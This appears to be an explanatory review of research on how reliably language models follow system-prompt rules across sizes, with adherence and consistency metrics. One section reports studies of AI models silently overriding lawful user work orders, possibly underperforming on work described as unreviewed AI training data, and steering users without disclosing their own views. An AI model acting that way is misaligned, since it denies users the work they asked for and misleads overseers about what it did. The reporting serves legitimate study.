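# Do system-prompt instructions produce reliable behaviour across language models of different capability?

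## What is a system prompt, and what counts as following it reliably?

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation to tell a language model how to behave. A company building a customer-service assistant might use one to set the assistant's name and tone, list the topics it may discuss and state the refund policy. OpenAI first offered the feature, with little documentation, to developers using its GPT models. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), who tested how well models obey system prompts, describe a rough consensus that has since formed that these prompts hold instructions that apply throughout the conversation and override conflicting instructions in other messages.

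Developers also use system prompts to govern what an assistant does and when. For example, an assistant may have a search engine, a calendar or a store of notes about the user, and the developer may want it to use these tools at the right moment without being asked. A behavioural protocol is a set of system-prompt instructions for when and how the assistant should act. A developer writes the protocol once, runs it many thousands of times, and may move it from a small, cheap model to a large one or back. Whether the same text then produces the same behaviour depends partly on what counts as following it.

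### How the text reaches the model

A language model receives the developer's instructions and the user's message in one sequence of tokens, which are word fragments and special symbols encoded as numbers. The software that runs the model starts with a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and some text, and a chat template converts the list into that sequence. In the documentation of Hugging Face, whose library is widely used to run open models, the system message usually comes first, followed by the user's message. Control tokens mark who is speaking, and they differ between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct has one token for the start of a user message and another for its end, while Zephyr-7B has a token that names the speaker. A model performs drastically worse with the wrong control tokens, so the template is distributed with the model. It is stored in the tokenizer,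 the component that splits text into tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates*.

The system prompt's authority comes from training, not from this procedure. Mu and colleagues describe its precedence as "not directly programmed but learned". The model is trained on conversations in which the good reply obeys the system prompt, and it learns to do the same to a greater or lesser degree. People often compare the system prompt to privileged access on a computer, which differs in that an operating system enforces privilege in code. Some templates do not mark the system prompt at all. The published template for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 puts it before the conversation with no identifying token, and Mu and colleagues infer that DeepSeek did not treat system-prompt following as a major priority.

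Models learn to follow instructions, but they can do so less reliably in a system message than in a user message. Mu and colleagues placed the same precise, checkable instructions either in the system message or at the start of the user message, changing nothing else. GPT-4o satisfied all the instructions in 84.3% of cases when they were in the user message and 78.1% when they were in the system message. DeepSeek V3 fell from 83.8% to 72.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 77.9% to 66.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro hardly changed. One small Llama model, which the researchers had trained on data rich in realistic system prompts, did better with the system message (59.6% against 56.0%). These models all date from 2024, so the gaps may be different in newer models. The result still matters because many studies of instruction following put their instructions in the user message, and a good score there does not guarantee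 the same score for a system prompt.

### Rules about output and rules about action

One of the real prompts that Mu and colleagues collected casts the model as Carlos, a duck in Baltimore's Inner Harbor. Carlos must answer only in quacks and descriptions of his movements. He also has a secret backstory, which he may reveal only if the user says an exact phrase. The quacking rule applies to every reply, so any reply tests it. But most conversations never include the phrase, and a thousand ordinary replies would provide no evidence that the model can reveal the backstory when the user says it.

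Research has concentrated on simple rules about a response's form, mostly its length and format, because a short program can check them. IFEval, the best-known benchmark, has 541 prompts covering 25 types of these rules, such as a minimum word count or an answer in a particular data format. A behavioural protocol is more demanding because the model has to notice that a condition holds and then do something the user did not request.

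Suppose an assistant has a memory, a searchable store of notes from earlier conversations, and its system prompt includes this line: "Whenever the user mentions a person you know, check your memory before replying." The user writes, "Priya is coming to dinner on Friday, what should I cook?" The notes record that Priya has a peanut allergy. An assistant that follows the rule finds the allergy and plans around it, while one that skips the search may give a fluent, well-organised recipe for satay, which usually contains peanuts.

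The mention of a known person is the trigger, the condition that should set off the action. The adherence rate is how often the model follows the instruction when it applies. Suppose that 50 out of 200 messages mention someone in memory, and the assistant searches on 40 of those 50. Its adherence rate is 80%, and the ten misses are under-triggering, which means failing to act when the trigger is present. If it also searches on 15 of the other 150 messages, it is over-triggering, or acting when the trigger is absent, on 10% of them. The adherence rate doesn't measure over-triggering, so an assistant that searched before every reply would score 100%, even though its unnecessary searches would cause delays, cost money and put irrelevant notes in the conversation.

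Even this simple rule is ambiguous. It is unclear whether "my sister" counts as a mention, or whether "Jordan" means a friend or the country. Whether the assistant "knows" a person depends on what is in its memory, which it may not be able to see until it searches. Some apparent disobedience will therefore be a reasonable reading of a vague rule, and anyone who measures adherence has to decide how to classify such cases before counting.

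### Being able and doing as told

Capability is how well a model performs tasks in general. Within one model family, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network) is a rough measure of it. Instruction-following strength is how dependably a model does what its instructions say. The memory assistant may be able to search its notes and use what it finds when the user tells it to, but still not do so on its own.

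Training can improve how well a model follows system prompts without improving its general capability. When Mu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B further training on system-prompt data, its score on checkable instructions in the system message rose from 66.2% to 83.8%, while its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 68.0% to 66.0%. The retrained model also beat DeepSeek R1, a far larger model, on every system-prompt benchmark in the comparison.

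Task success is also a poor measure of obedience, as *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) showed with simulated customer service. The agent, a language model that takes actions through tools over several steps, has a shop's or an airline's policy as its system prompt and talks to a customer played by another model. It succeeds if the database ends in the correct state and its messages contain the information the customer needed. When the researchers deleted the policy from the system prompt, GPT-4o's success rate on the retail tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its successes there had probably come from common sense rather than the policy. On the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, its rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. GPT-3.5's rate on the airline tasks fell only from 10.8% to 9.6%, apparently because it could make little use of the policy even when it had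 it.

An agent can also pass this scoring while breaking a rule. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that issues a return without the explicit customer confirmation that the policy requires. The agent passes because the final database is correct.

### Consistency and the wider idea of reliability

Two assistants with the same 80% adherence rate can behave quite differently. An assistant is consistent across repeated runs if it does the same thing whenever it receives the same message under the same prompt. It is consistent across rewordings if it responds the same way to "Priya is coming to dinner" and "I'm cooking for Priya", or to two phrasings of the developer's rule. Behaviour is consistent across models if the rule is still followed when the model changes. An assistant that always searches on one phrasing and never on another is perfectly consistent across runs but inconsistent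 across rewordings, so a good result on one of these tests does not imply a good result on the others.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) places such questions in a broader framework of four dimensions and twelve metrics, based on a survey of how aviation, nuclear power, car making and other safety-critical industries treat reliability.

| Dimension | Question | What the metrics cover |
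|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, cost and time |
| Robustness | Does it keep working when conditions change? | Tool failures, changed data formats, paraphrased instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Calibration, ability to tell successes from failures, a score combining both |
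| Safety | How often does it break constraints, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

The overall score averages the first three rows. It omits safety, because an average would hide a rare catastrophe behind many harmless runs.

Rabanser and colleagues applied the scheme to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested each agent five times per task on GAIA, a set of general research tasks, and on the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that other researchers had verified as free of errors. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved noticeably. Outcome consistency stayed low in every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures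 well, but many did worse when the researchers paraphrased the task.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited because they used only two benchmarks, each with a single harness (the software that supplies the model's prompt and tools and carries out its tool calls). They also argue that reliability is distinct from capability, against the objection that the two are the same because a model that never fails is automatically consistent. They reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy, since two models with the same lower score can fail in very different ways.

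### Measuring repeated success: pass@k and pass^k

Two models can both average 90% on a set of tasks in different ways. Model A always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, while Model B has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any task. A benchmark that runs each task once cannot distinguish them.

Pass@k and pass^k can distinguish a model that always fails on some tasks from one that occasionally fails on any task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It comes from code generation, where a program can run the attempts against tests and keep one that works. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced for customer service, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. Suppose model A always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while model B has a 90% chance of succeeding on each attempt at any task. For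 model A, both metrics equal 0.90 for any k. For model B, pass@8 is 1 − 0.1^8, or almost 1, while pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 0.43. Pass^k is the relevant metric for a behavioural protocol, because nobody chooses the best of eight replies from the memory assistant. Model A's failures are also easier to manage, since a developer can find them and work around them.

In practice one has to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of runs. If a model succeeds in c out of n runs of a task, the estimates are:

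- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over tasks
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over tasks

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and it is zero when n is less than k. The formula for pass^k gives the share of all possible selections of k runs in which every run succeeded. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 8, pass^k is 9/45, or 0.20.

Averaged over tasks, this scoring gives model B's true value of 0.43, although it seems to score the model too low. In ten runs, model B succeeds every time on about 35% of tasks, which score 1, nine times on about 39%, which score 0.20, and eight times on about 19%, which score 0.02. Raising each task's observed success rate to the eighth power instead would give an average of about 0.55, which is too high.

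Real agents fall between A and B. In older results on the retail tasks of τ-bench, GPT-4o averaged just over 60%, and its pass^8 was below 25%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved a core group of tasks nearly every time. The attempts were not exact repetitions, because Yao and colleagues set the sampling temperature, which controls randomness in the choice of tokens, to zero for the agent but one for the simulated customer. Much of the variation probably came from the customer's wording, so pass^k on τ-bench mixes consistency across runs with consistency across rewordings.

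Because pass^k falls whenever average success falls, it does not measure consistency alone. *SEATauBench* (2026), an adaptation of the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by pass@1, the ordinary success rate. At k = 8, model A gets a ratio of 1 and model B about 0.48. For each task with success rate p, Rabanser and colleagues instead compute (2p − 1)², which is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. Model A again gets 1, and model B gets 0.64.

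### Measuring rewordings: reliable@k

A model can respond consistently to the same prompt and still fail when the wording changes. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; ACL conference, July 2026) tests for this with "cousin prompts", which are very similar but differ in some detail. Its metric, reliable@k, gives a model credit for a group of k cousin prompts only if the model gets every one right.

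The IFEval++ benchmark expands each of the 541 IFEval prompts into a group of ten, made up of the original and nine variants. Three variants rephrase the request, three add a compatible requirement as a distractor, and three slightly change the constraint or the task, such as asking for a blog post of "around 450 words" instead of "at least 400 words". The instructions are in the user message, and the system prompt is either the model's default or empty.

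Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, 20 proprietary and 26 open. GPT-5 had the smallest relative drop, 18.3%, from 95.9% accuracy on the original prompts to 78.4% on reliable@10. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, had the largest, 61.8%, from 58.0% to 22.2%. Among the proprietary models, an old version of GPT-3.5 had the largest drop, 54.7%. The ranking also changed between the two measures, with Gemma-3-27B rising from 17th among the open models on the original prompts to 7th on reliable@10.

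Some of each drop is expected, since getting ten prompts right is harder than getting one right. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each cousin, it would pass a whole group only about 66% of the time. It actually passed 78.4% of groups, so its failures cluster in certain groups. Some cousins go beyond rewording and add a distractor, which is an extra requirement in the same message. Distractors lowered scores more than rephrasing did. On groups of four (the original and three cousins), GPT-5 scored 90.4% with rephrasings and 86.5% with distractors, while Qwen3-0.6B scored 41.4% and 33.3%.

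Dong and colleagues also repeated each original prompt ten times on four of the open models, using random sampling, which allows a comparison with pass^10.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | pass^10 (%) | reliable@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 |

Llama-3.3-70B's score fell by 6.5 points when the same prompt was repeated and by 21.1 points when it was tested on cousin prompts. A developer who tested the memory assistant by sending "Priya is coming to dinner" ten times could easily overestimate its reliability.

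In a smaller experiment, Dong and colleagues varied the system prompt while keeping the user messages fixed. Some prompts that gave the model a persona lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%, and one of them markedly worsened Qwen3-8B's performance but had little or no effect on Llama-3.3-70B. A system prompt that explicitly encouraged better instruction-following brought no improvement.

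## Do more capable models follow instructions better?

More capable models are usually better at following instructions that are hard to understand and apply. They are not reliably better when an instruction conflicts with a pattern in the conversation or with preferences they learned in training. Two of the strongest current models also silently change what a user asked for far more often than their competitors do.

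The effect of capability is hard to isolate by comparing unrelated models. When Dong and colleagues reworded their prompts, GPT-5's performance dropped much less than a very small Qwen model's, but different companies trained the two models, using different data and methods. Comparing different sizes of one model family is fairer.

### Five sizes of one model

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, tested five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. The models share an architecture and a recipe for post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so they differ mainly in size. Each model received instructions that contradict the usual aim of a task. It had to pick a wrong option on multiple-choice questions, report the opposite of the true sentiment of short texts, and give twice the correct answer to arithmetic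 word problems. Each model also answered every item under an ordinary instruction, such as "Answer the multiple-choice question correctly." The researchers put the instruction in the same prompt as the question, not in a system prompt.

Their main measure is the Instruction-Following Failure Rate, or IFFR. It covers only the items that the model answers correctly under the ordinary instruction, and gives the share of those on which it still returns the correct answer after being told not to:

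IFFR = P(correct answer under the contrary instruction | correct answer under the ordinary instruction)

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. When told to choose a wrong option, it still chooses the right one on 60 of those 80, so its IFFR is 75%. The IFFR covers only those 80 questions because a model that doesn't know an answer will often pick a wrong option out of ignorance, which would look like following the instruction.

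The table shows the IFFR as a percentage, where lower is better. Each figure is an average over three wordings of the instruction, and the 4B and 9B models were especially sensitive to the wording.

| Task | Dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong option | RACE-Middle (reading comprehension) | 95.72 | 97.97 | 80.74 | 25.09 | 4.15 |
| Wrong option | ARC-Challenge (school science) | 79.75 | 92.06 | 36.06 | 20.06 | 0.53 |
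| Wrong option | OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 70.63 | 83.64 | 30.80 | 15.73 | 1.38 |
| Opposite sentiment | Multi-class Sentiment (social media) | 95.71 | 89.80 | 29.45 | 20.04 | 2.74 |
| Opposite sentiment | Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 93.57 | 84.14 | 36.83 | 49.92 | 8.63 |
| Opposite sentiment | FinancialPhraseBank (financial news) | 97.67 | 94.06 | 32.54 | 57.29 | 2.38 |
| Twice the answer | MAWPS | 60.83 | 24.21 | 25.23 | 4.19 | 5.61 |
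| Twice the answer | Calc-asdiv-a | 60.14 | 24.18 | 29.73 | 6.31 | 1.41 |
| Twice the answer | MultiArith | 60.69 | 21.51 | 19.91 | 5.19 | 17.73 |

The smallest model failed on 95.72% of the RACE-Middle questions it could answer, and the largest on 4.15%. On ARC-Challenge, the rate fell from 79.75% to 0.53%. The sentiment results separate task ability from instruction-following most clearly, because even the 0.8B model judged 82% to 93% of the texts correctly under the ordinary instruction. Telling it to report the opposite sentiment had almost no effect on the social-media texts, where it reported the true sentiment 89.00% of the time, compared with 88.08% under the ordinary instruction.

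Instruction-following did not improve with every increase in model size. On all three multiple-choice sets, the 2B model had a higher failure rate than the 0.8B model. The smaller model probably knew the right answers less reliably, so a change of wording could make it choose a wrong option by accident, which the IFFR counts as success. The 9B model did worse than the 4B model on film reviews and financial news.

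MultiArith is the main exception at the top of the range. The 27B model solved 97% of its 180 problems under the ordinary instruction, but when told to double the answer, it gave the undoubled answer to 17.73% of those, or about 31 problems. The 9B model did this on 5.19% of the problems it could solve, or about 7. Farajidizaji and Raina take this as a sign that the largest model sometimes reverts to the usual task of giving the correct answer. However, the dataset is small, and the 27B model did well on the other two arithmetic sets.

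A low IFFR is weaker evidence of obedience in arithmetic than in the sentiment task. With only two sentiment labels, a model that avoids the true one must give the opposite. In arithmetic, an answer that is neither the correct one nor its double also doesn't count as a failure. The 2B model's 21.51% on MultiArith is therefore little evidence that it doubled any answers, and it is calculated from only about 11 problems that the model could solve in the first place.

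The tests also didn't let the models reason before answering. The researchers switched off Qwen's thinking mode. On the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, they read the answer from the first token's probabilities, so the model had to find the right answer and avoid it in a single step. Models that reason first may do better.

Few developers want wrong answers, but many rules in a behavioural protocol also go against a model's default. A model asked about dinner for Priya would normally just answer, but the memory rule requires it to search first. The Qwen results suggest that a very small model may still follow the default even when it could easily search.

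### With and without a system prompt

If stronger models make better use of instructions, removing the system prompt should reduce their performance more. Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this on three models in *One Battle After Another*. Their benchmark, EvolIF, simulates a user who keeps adding, changing and dropping requirements, such as a length limit or a set number of bullet points, and gives up after three failures in a row. The researchers ran 50 randomly chosen conversations with and without the default system prompt, which explains the task in general terms.

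In the table, robustness is the share of turns on which the model met every requirement, averaged over conversations. Length is the average number of turns before the user gave up.

| Model | Robustness with prompt (%) | Robustness without (%) | Length with prompt | Length without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.49 | 52.22 | 15.64 | 10.96 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 46.27 | 43.27 | 8.94 | 8.16 |
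| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.65 | 37.54 | 7.22 | 7.72 |

Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the three models, had the largest drop in performance without the prompt, while Llama 4 did slightly better without it. Similarly, when Yao and colleagues deleted the airline policy, GPT-4o's performance dropped more than GPT-3.5's.

However, the evidence is thin, with only three models from three companies, and Llama 4 gained less than two points. That gain could be noise, because the same model's robustness varied between 36.4% and 39.4% in the main experiment as the researchers increased the sample from 30 to 150 conversations. The specific requirements were also in the user's messages rather than the system prompt, so the experiment shows how much general guidance in a system prompt helps, not how reliably a model follows specific rules placed there.

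### Following an instruction against a pattern

Even a strong model can do a task well and still fail to follow instructions. Farajidizaji and Raina cite MathIF, a benchmark by Fu and colleagues (2026) that gives reasoning models mathematical problems together with constraints from the user. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer. Fu and colleagues found that models with better mathematical reasoning do not necessarily follow the constraints better.

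In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) give models a very simple instruction and a conversation history that makes it harder to follow. In one condition, the user tells the model to answer every question with "USA". They then insert between 1 and 50 exchanges in which the assistant appears to have answered "EU" each time, and ask one more question. The model can follow the instruction or continue the pattern. The instruction is in the user message, and the system prompt contains only a line telling the model it is a helpful assistant.

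The study tested 13 models on two groups of instructions. Fixed-output instructions require the same word or sentence every time. Task-based instructions require a full reply of a certain kind, such as a translation into Russian when the earlier replies were in French, or code in JavaScript when the earlier code was in Python. The table shows how often some of the models followed the instruction, averaged over all conversation lengths.

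| Model | Fixed output (%) | Task-based (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 67 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10 | 57 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8 | 38 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4 | 42 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 32 |

Model size explains little of this. Llama 3.3 and Hermes-4 both have 70 billion parameters, but their fixed-output scores are at opposite ends of the range. The larger Gemma model was clearly worse than the smaller one on fixed outputs and only a little better on task-based instructions. The larger Qwen3 model was no better than the smaller one on either type of instruction, although size helped a lot in the Qwen3.5 study.

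Camassa and Shiller also compared each model's score with its results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and IFBench, which tests precise instruction following. Neither benchmark correlated significantly with scores on fixed outputs. They report that capability predicts robustness on task-based instructions, but their figures support this only weakly. The correlation was 0.35 (p = 0.24) with GPQA and 0.55 (p = 0.052) with IFBench. Because IFBench measures instruction following, the second correlation mostly relates one kind of instruction following to another. With 13 models, a correlation must reach about 0.55 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a real but moderate effect of capability.

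The difference between the two groups of instructions seems to come from how varied the replies are. In a follow-up, Camassa and Shiller asked three models to classify each question in one word as science or humanities, which requires reading the question. The models were about as fragile on this task as on the fixed outputs. When asked to write a few sentences about an unrelated topic, they were at least as robust as on the task-based instructions. The researchers suggest that a repeated one-word reply gives the model's copying mechanisms an exact string to reproduce, while varied text does not.

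Greater capability can make a model more likely to continue a pattern it has been told to break. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models do worse, includes one that tests this with repetitive patterns. All the models did poorly, but the smallest version of nearly every series got some items right, while most larger versions got none. One suggested explanation is that the small models were worse at detecting the pattern, so it influenced them less. Among the larger models, only GPT-4 and an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 got any right, so further scale or training may reverse the effect.

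In the newer study, reasoning and training made more difference than size. When the models reasoned before answering, Hermes-4 rose from 2% to 68% on fixed outputs, and GPT-5.2 rose from 57% to 92% on task-based instructions. Even then, Hermes-4's reasoning sometimes correctly identified what the instruction required, but its answer followed the pattern instead. The researchers also tested one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, at three stages of its post-training. The largest gain came from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

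### When the model prefers something else

Some of the instructions in this experiment come in pairs. In one, the model must always say "I love being helpful" against a pattern of "I hate being helpful", and in the other, the two sentences are swapped. Both instructions are equally easy to understand and carry out, so any difference in how often models follow them must come from their content. On average, the 13 models followed the instruction 32% of the time for the friendly sentence and 18% for the hostile one.

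When told to produce a fixed output, Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of instructions that agreed with its trained values or with the facts, and 6% of those that did not. This was by far the largest gap of any model tested, while Llama 3.3 70B's was one point. The 6% does not measure preference alone, because when Opus was told to say that it hated being helpful, its trained preference and the pattern in the conversation both worked against the instruction. The gap also depended on the task. When models were told to express a liking for or dislike of helpfulness in longer replies, the gap was only one point for Opus and 48 points for GPT-5.2, and Kimi K2 followed the hostile instruction more often than the friendly one.

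Such conditions are artificial, because no business needs an assistant that says it hates being helpful. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) looked for a similar effect in ordinary office work. The study gave 15 proprietary and open models 145 lawful, clear work orders from a business user, such as writing up negotiated payment terms, drafting an HR policy or updating an internal programming interface. A model could write what the user wanted, or keep its suggested changes visibly separate from the main draft. If it weakened or altered the instruction without flagging the change, AlShikh counted this as a silent override.

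Claude Opus 5.5 silently overrode 42.8% of the orders and Claude Fable 5.2 overrode 29.7%. The other 13 models together did so 5.8% of the time. The highest among them were Gemini 4 Neon at 13.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 12.4%, and the remaining eleven averaged about 4.5%. Excluding orders that produced no usable result raises the two Claude rates to 46.3% and 35.8%.

| Business area | Two Claude models (%) | Other 13 models (%) |
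|---|---|---|
| Legal | 70.8 | 19.9 |
| HR | 66.7 | 5.1 |
| Healthcare operations | 65.4 | 5.9 |
| Financial and wealth management | 65.4 | 6.5 |

A badly drafted document in these areas can hurt someone, and a cautious model would probably add protections or soften a term. The other models' rate was also highest in legal work. This fits the idea that the models were substituting their own judgement, since a general inability to follow instructions should not be so concentrated in sensitive subjects.

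A silent override is harder to score than a word count. Changing a requested payment deadline from ten days to thirty is clearly an override, but if the draft adds "where reasonably practicable", one lawyer may see a weakened obligation and another may see normal drafting. The rates depend on how the scorer judges such cases. Since every model received the same instructions, the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages, unless the scoring penalises one company's drafting style.

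AlShikh also challenged the Claude models about 65 of their overrides over four turns. In 75.4% of these cases the model admitted that it had substituted its own judgement, and in 20.0% it deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats. The admissions are weak evidence of what caused the overrides. Breunig (2026) argues in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that a model's apology is not evidence of anything, because a model will readily apologise when a user complains. Models can also be badly wrong about their own behaviour. When Camassa and Shiller asked Llama 3.3 70B to predict its next reply, it predicted that it would follow the instruction 14% of the time, but it followed it 93% of the time.

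Breunig was writing about a dispute that began in late November 2026, shortly before AlShikh's study appeared, when users accused Claude of sabotaging their work, especially in machine-learning research. Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* that Anthropic said the model was being too cautious. A spokesperson, Edwin Wee Arbus, said the company does not degrade answers about AI research when the model is in use, but had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. These remarks came before AlShikh's paper and concern a different kind of work, so they are not a response to its findings on business documents.

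The dispute does show how easily a user can suspect a model of holding back when its training has left it less able to do a task. In the launch announcement, which Breunig quotes, Anthropic states that Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of Opus 5.5 in areas such as optimising low-level code for AI chips, although the underlying model is more capable in general.

Early tests of the sabotage claim were inconclusive. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026), in *Claude正暗中搞砸用户的工作？* ("Is Claude secretly ruining users' work?"), described 295 coding sessions with an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5. In some of them, researchers told the agent that its code would become training data for another AI model and that no human would review it. Compared with sessions under the ordinary instruction, the agent took about 42% longer and its success rate at optimising code was 25% lower. In a larger follow-up,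 the loss of quality shrank to 7%, and the researchers could not establish that the loss was real.

Other models besides Claude also substitute their own view without telling the user. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) examined replies in which six models steered a user away from the opinion the user was leaning towards. Five of the models disclosed that they held a view of their own in only 0% to 11% of these replies, while Claude Sonnet did so in 43%. Models have more freedom when giving advice than when carrying out a work order, but the result is a reason not to read AlShikh's ranking as a general ranking of honesty.

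### Why the two kinds of failure may scale differently

A model may break a rule through lack of ability, by overlooking it, losing track of it or failing to suppress a habit that the rule forbids. It may also override a rule that it understands and could follow, because its training has led it to treat something else as better. Greater capability should reduce the first kind of failure, as it did in the Qwen3.5 study, but it could increase overrides, which take skill. To soften a harsh payment clause, for example, a model has to recognise that the clause is harsh, know what a milder one looks like and fit it smoothly into the contract. A model that can't do this will probably copy out the terms it received.

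The two can be put into one simple formula. Let a be the probability that the model can apply the rule on a given occasion, and let o be the probability that it overrides the rule when it could have followed it. Then

adherence rate = a × (1 − o)

Suppose that a small model has a = 0.60 and o = 0.01, a medium one has 0.95 and 0.05, and a large one has 0.99 and 0.30. Their adherence rates are about 59%, 90% and 69%. These invented numbers show how adherence could rise with capability and then fall, even though the largest model understands the rule best.

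The evidence for a rising o is much weaker than the evidence for a rising a. AlShikh compared different companies' models, not sizes of one family, so the study cannot separate the effect of capability from that of training. Opus 5.5 also overrode more orders than Fable 5.2, although Fable is generally more capable. Two Claude models overrode far more orders than strong models from Google and OpenAI, which suggests that Anthropic's training is a large part of the cause. Most plausibly, capability makes skilful overrides possible, and training determines how often they happen. If so, a company could reduce overrides without making its model less capable.

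Distinguishing inability from override takes a deliberate test, because both appear in the logs as a broken rule. Camassa and Shiller's experiment uses mirrored pairs, which hold the difficulty of the instruction constant and change only whether the model is likely to agree with it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes another method, for cases in which a user's message conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. The researchers ask the model separately whether the message conflicts with the instruction and, after it has replied, whether the reply violated the instruction. A model that correctly identifies the conflict and still breaks the rule has not simply missed the conflict. That does not prove an override, though, since Hermes-4 also reasoned to the right answer and then failed to give it.

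Either cause could explain a missing search by the memory assistant. Suppose the user writes, "Priya is coming to dinner on Friday, how do I spell 'hors d'oeuvres'?" A small model may fail to connect Priya's name with the rule. A stronger one may make the connection but skip the search because a spelling question doesn't seem to need it. The omission does no harm here, and some developers would welcome it, but this developer wrote "whenever", and the notes might record that Priya has cancelled. Moving to a larger model would probably fix the small model's mistake but not necessarily the stronger model's, which is also harder to notice because the reply is correct and doesn't show that the assistant skipped a step.

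## Is behaviour more variable in weaker models, and why?

Weaker models are often less consistent than stronger ones, but the weakest model is not always the most variable. A model that almost never follows a rule is nearly as predictable as one that almost always does. Behaviour is least predictable when a model follows the rule about half the time, and within a model family this may happen at one of the middle sizes.

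The common claim that weaker models vary more has support. *MemCog* (2026), which presents a memory system for assistants, lists larger variance in weaker models among its limitations. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), models answered each multiple-choice question ten times. At their best temperature settings, the small models were consistent on 53% to 79% of the questions and the medium-sized ones on 96% to 99%. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that larger models within each series were systematically less sensitive to wording.

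### Variability peaks in the middle

Each time a rule applies, a model either follows it (score 1) or doesn't (score 0). If it follows the rule with probability p, the variance of the score is p(1 − p). This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. The chance that two independent runs get different scores is twice the variance.

| Probability of following the rule | Variance | Chance that two runs differ |
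|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 9.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 50% |
| 0.97 | 0.029 | 5.8% |

With a p of 0.05, the memory assistant misses Priya's allergy nearly every time, and its developer will soon notice. At 0.50, it may pass a test in the morning and fail it in the afternoon. The consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues use, (2p − 1)², equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), so the first model in the table scores almost as well (0.81) as the last (0.88).

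As models improve from a very low level, their variability should first rise and then fall. A study whose smallest models are already near the midpoint will show only the fall.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found that the relationship between accuracy and consistency in question answering differed between small and large models. They gave 34 models the questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, each in its original form and five paraphrases. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the less accurate ones gave more consistent answers (a correlation of −0.51 between accuracy and consistency). Among larger models, the more accurate ones were more consistent (0.79). Four of the weakest models, with between 560 million and about 7 billion parameters, had the same scores as one another on all six benchmarks,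 which would happen if all four chose the same option every time.

The pattern can also depend on the task. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen3 on paraphrased questions, without random sampling. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the smallest model (0.6B) got 63% of the original questions right and gave conflicting results across paraphrases on 48% of the questions. The largest (32B) got 94% right and gave conflicting results on 16%, which fits the common claim that weaker models are more variable.

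On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the 0.6B model got nothing right and conflicted on only 8% of questions, while the 1.7B model conflicted on 47% and the 32B model on 35%. Answers were graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Because the 1.7B model was right only about 1% of the time, most of its conflicts must have been between answering wrongly and declining to answer. The wording changed whether it attempted the question, which is more relevant to a behavioural protocol than whether the answer is right.

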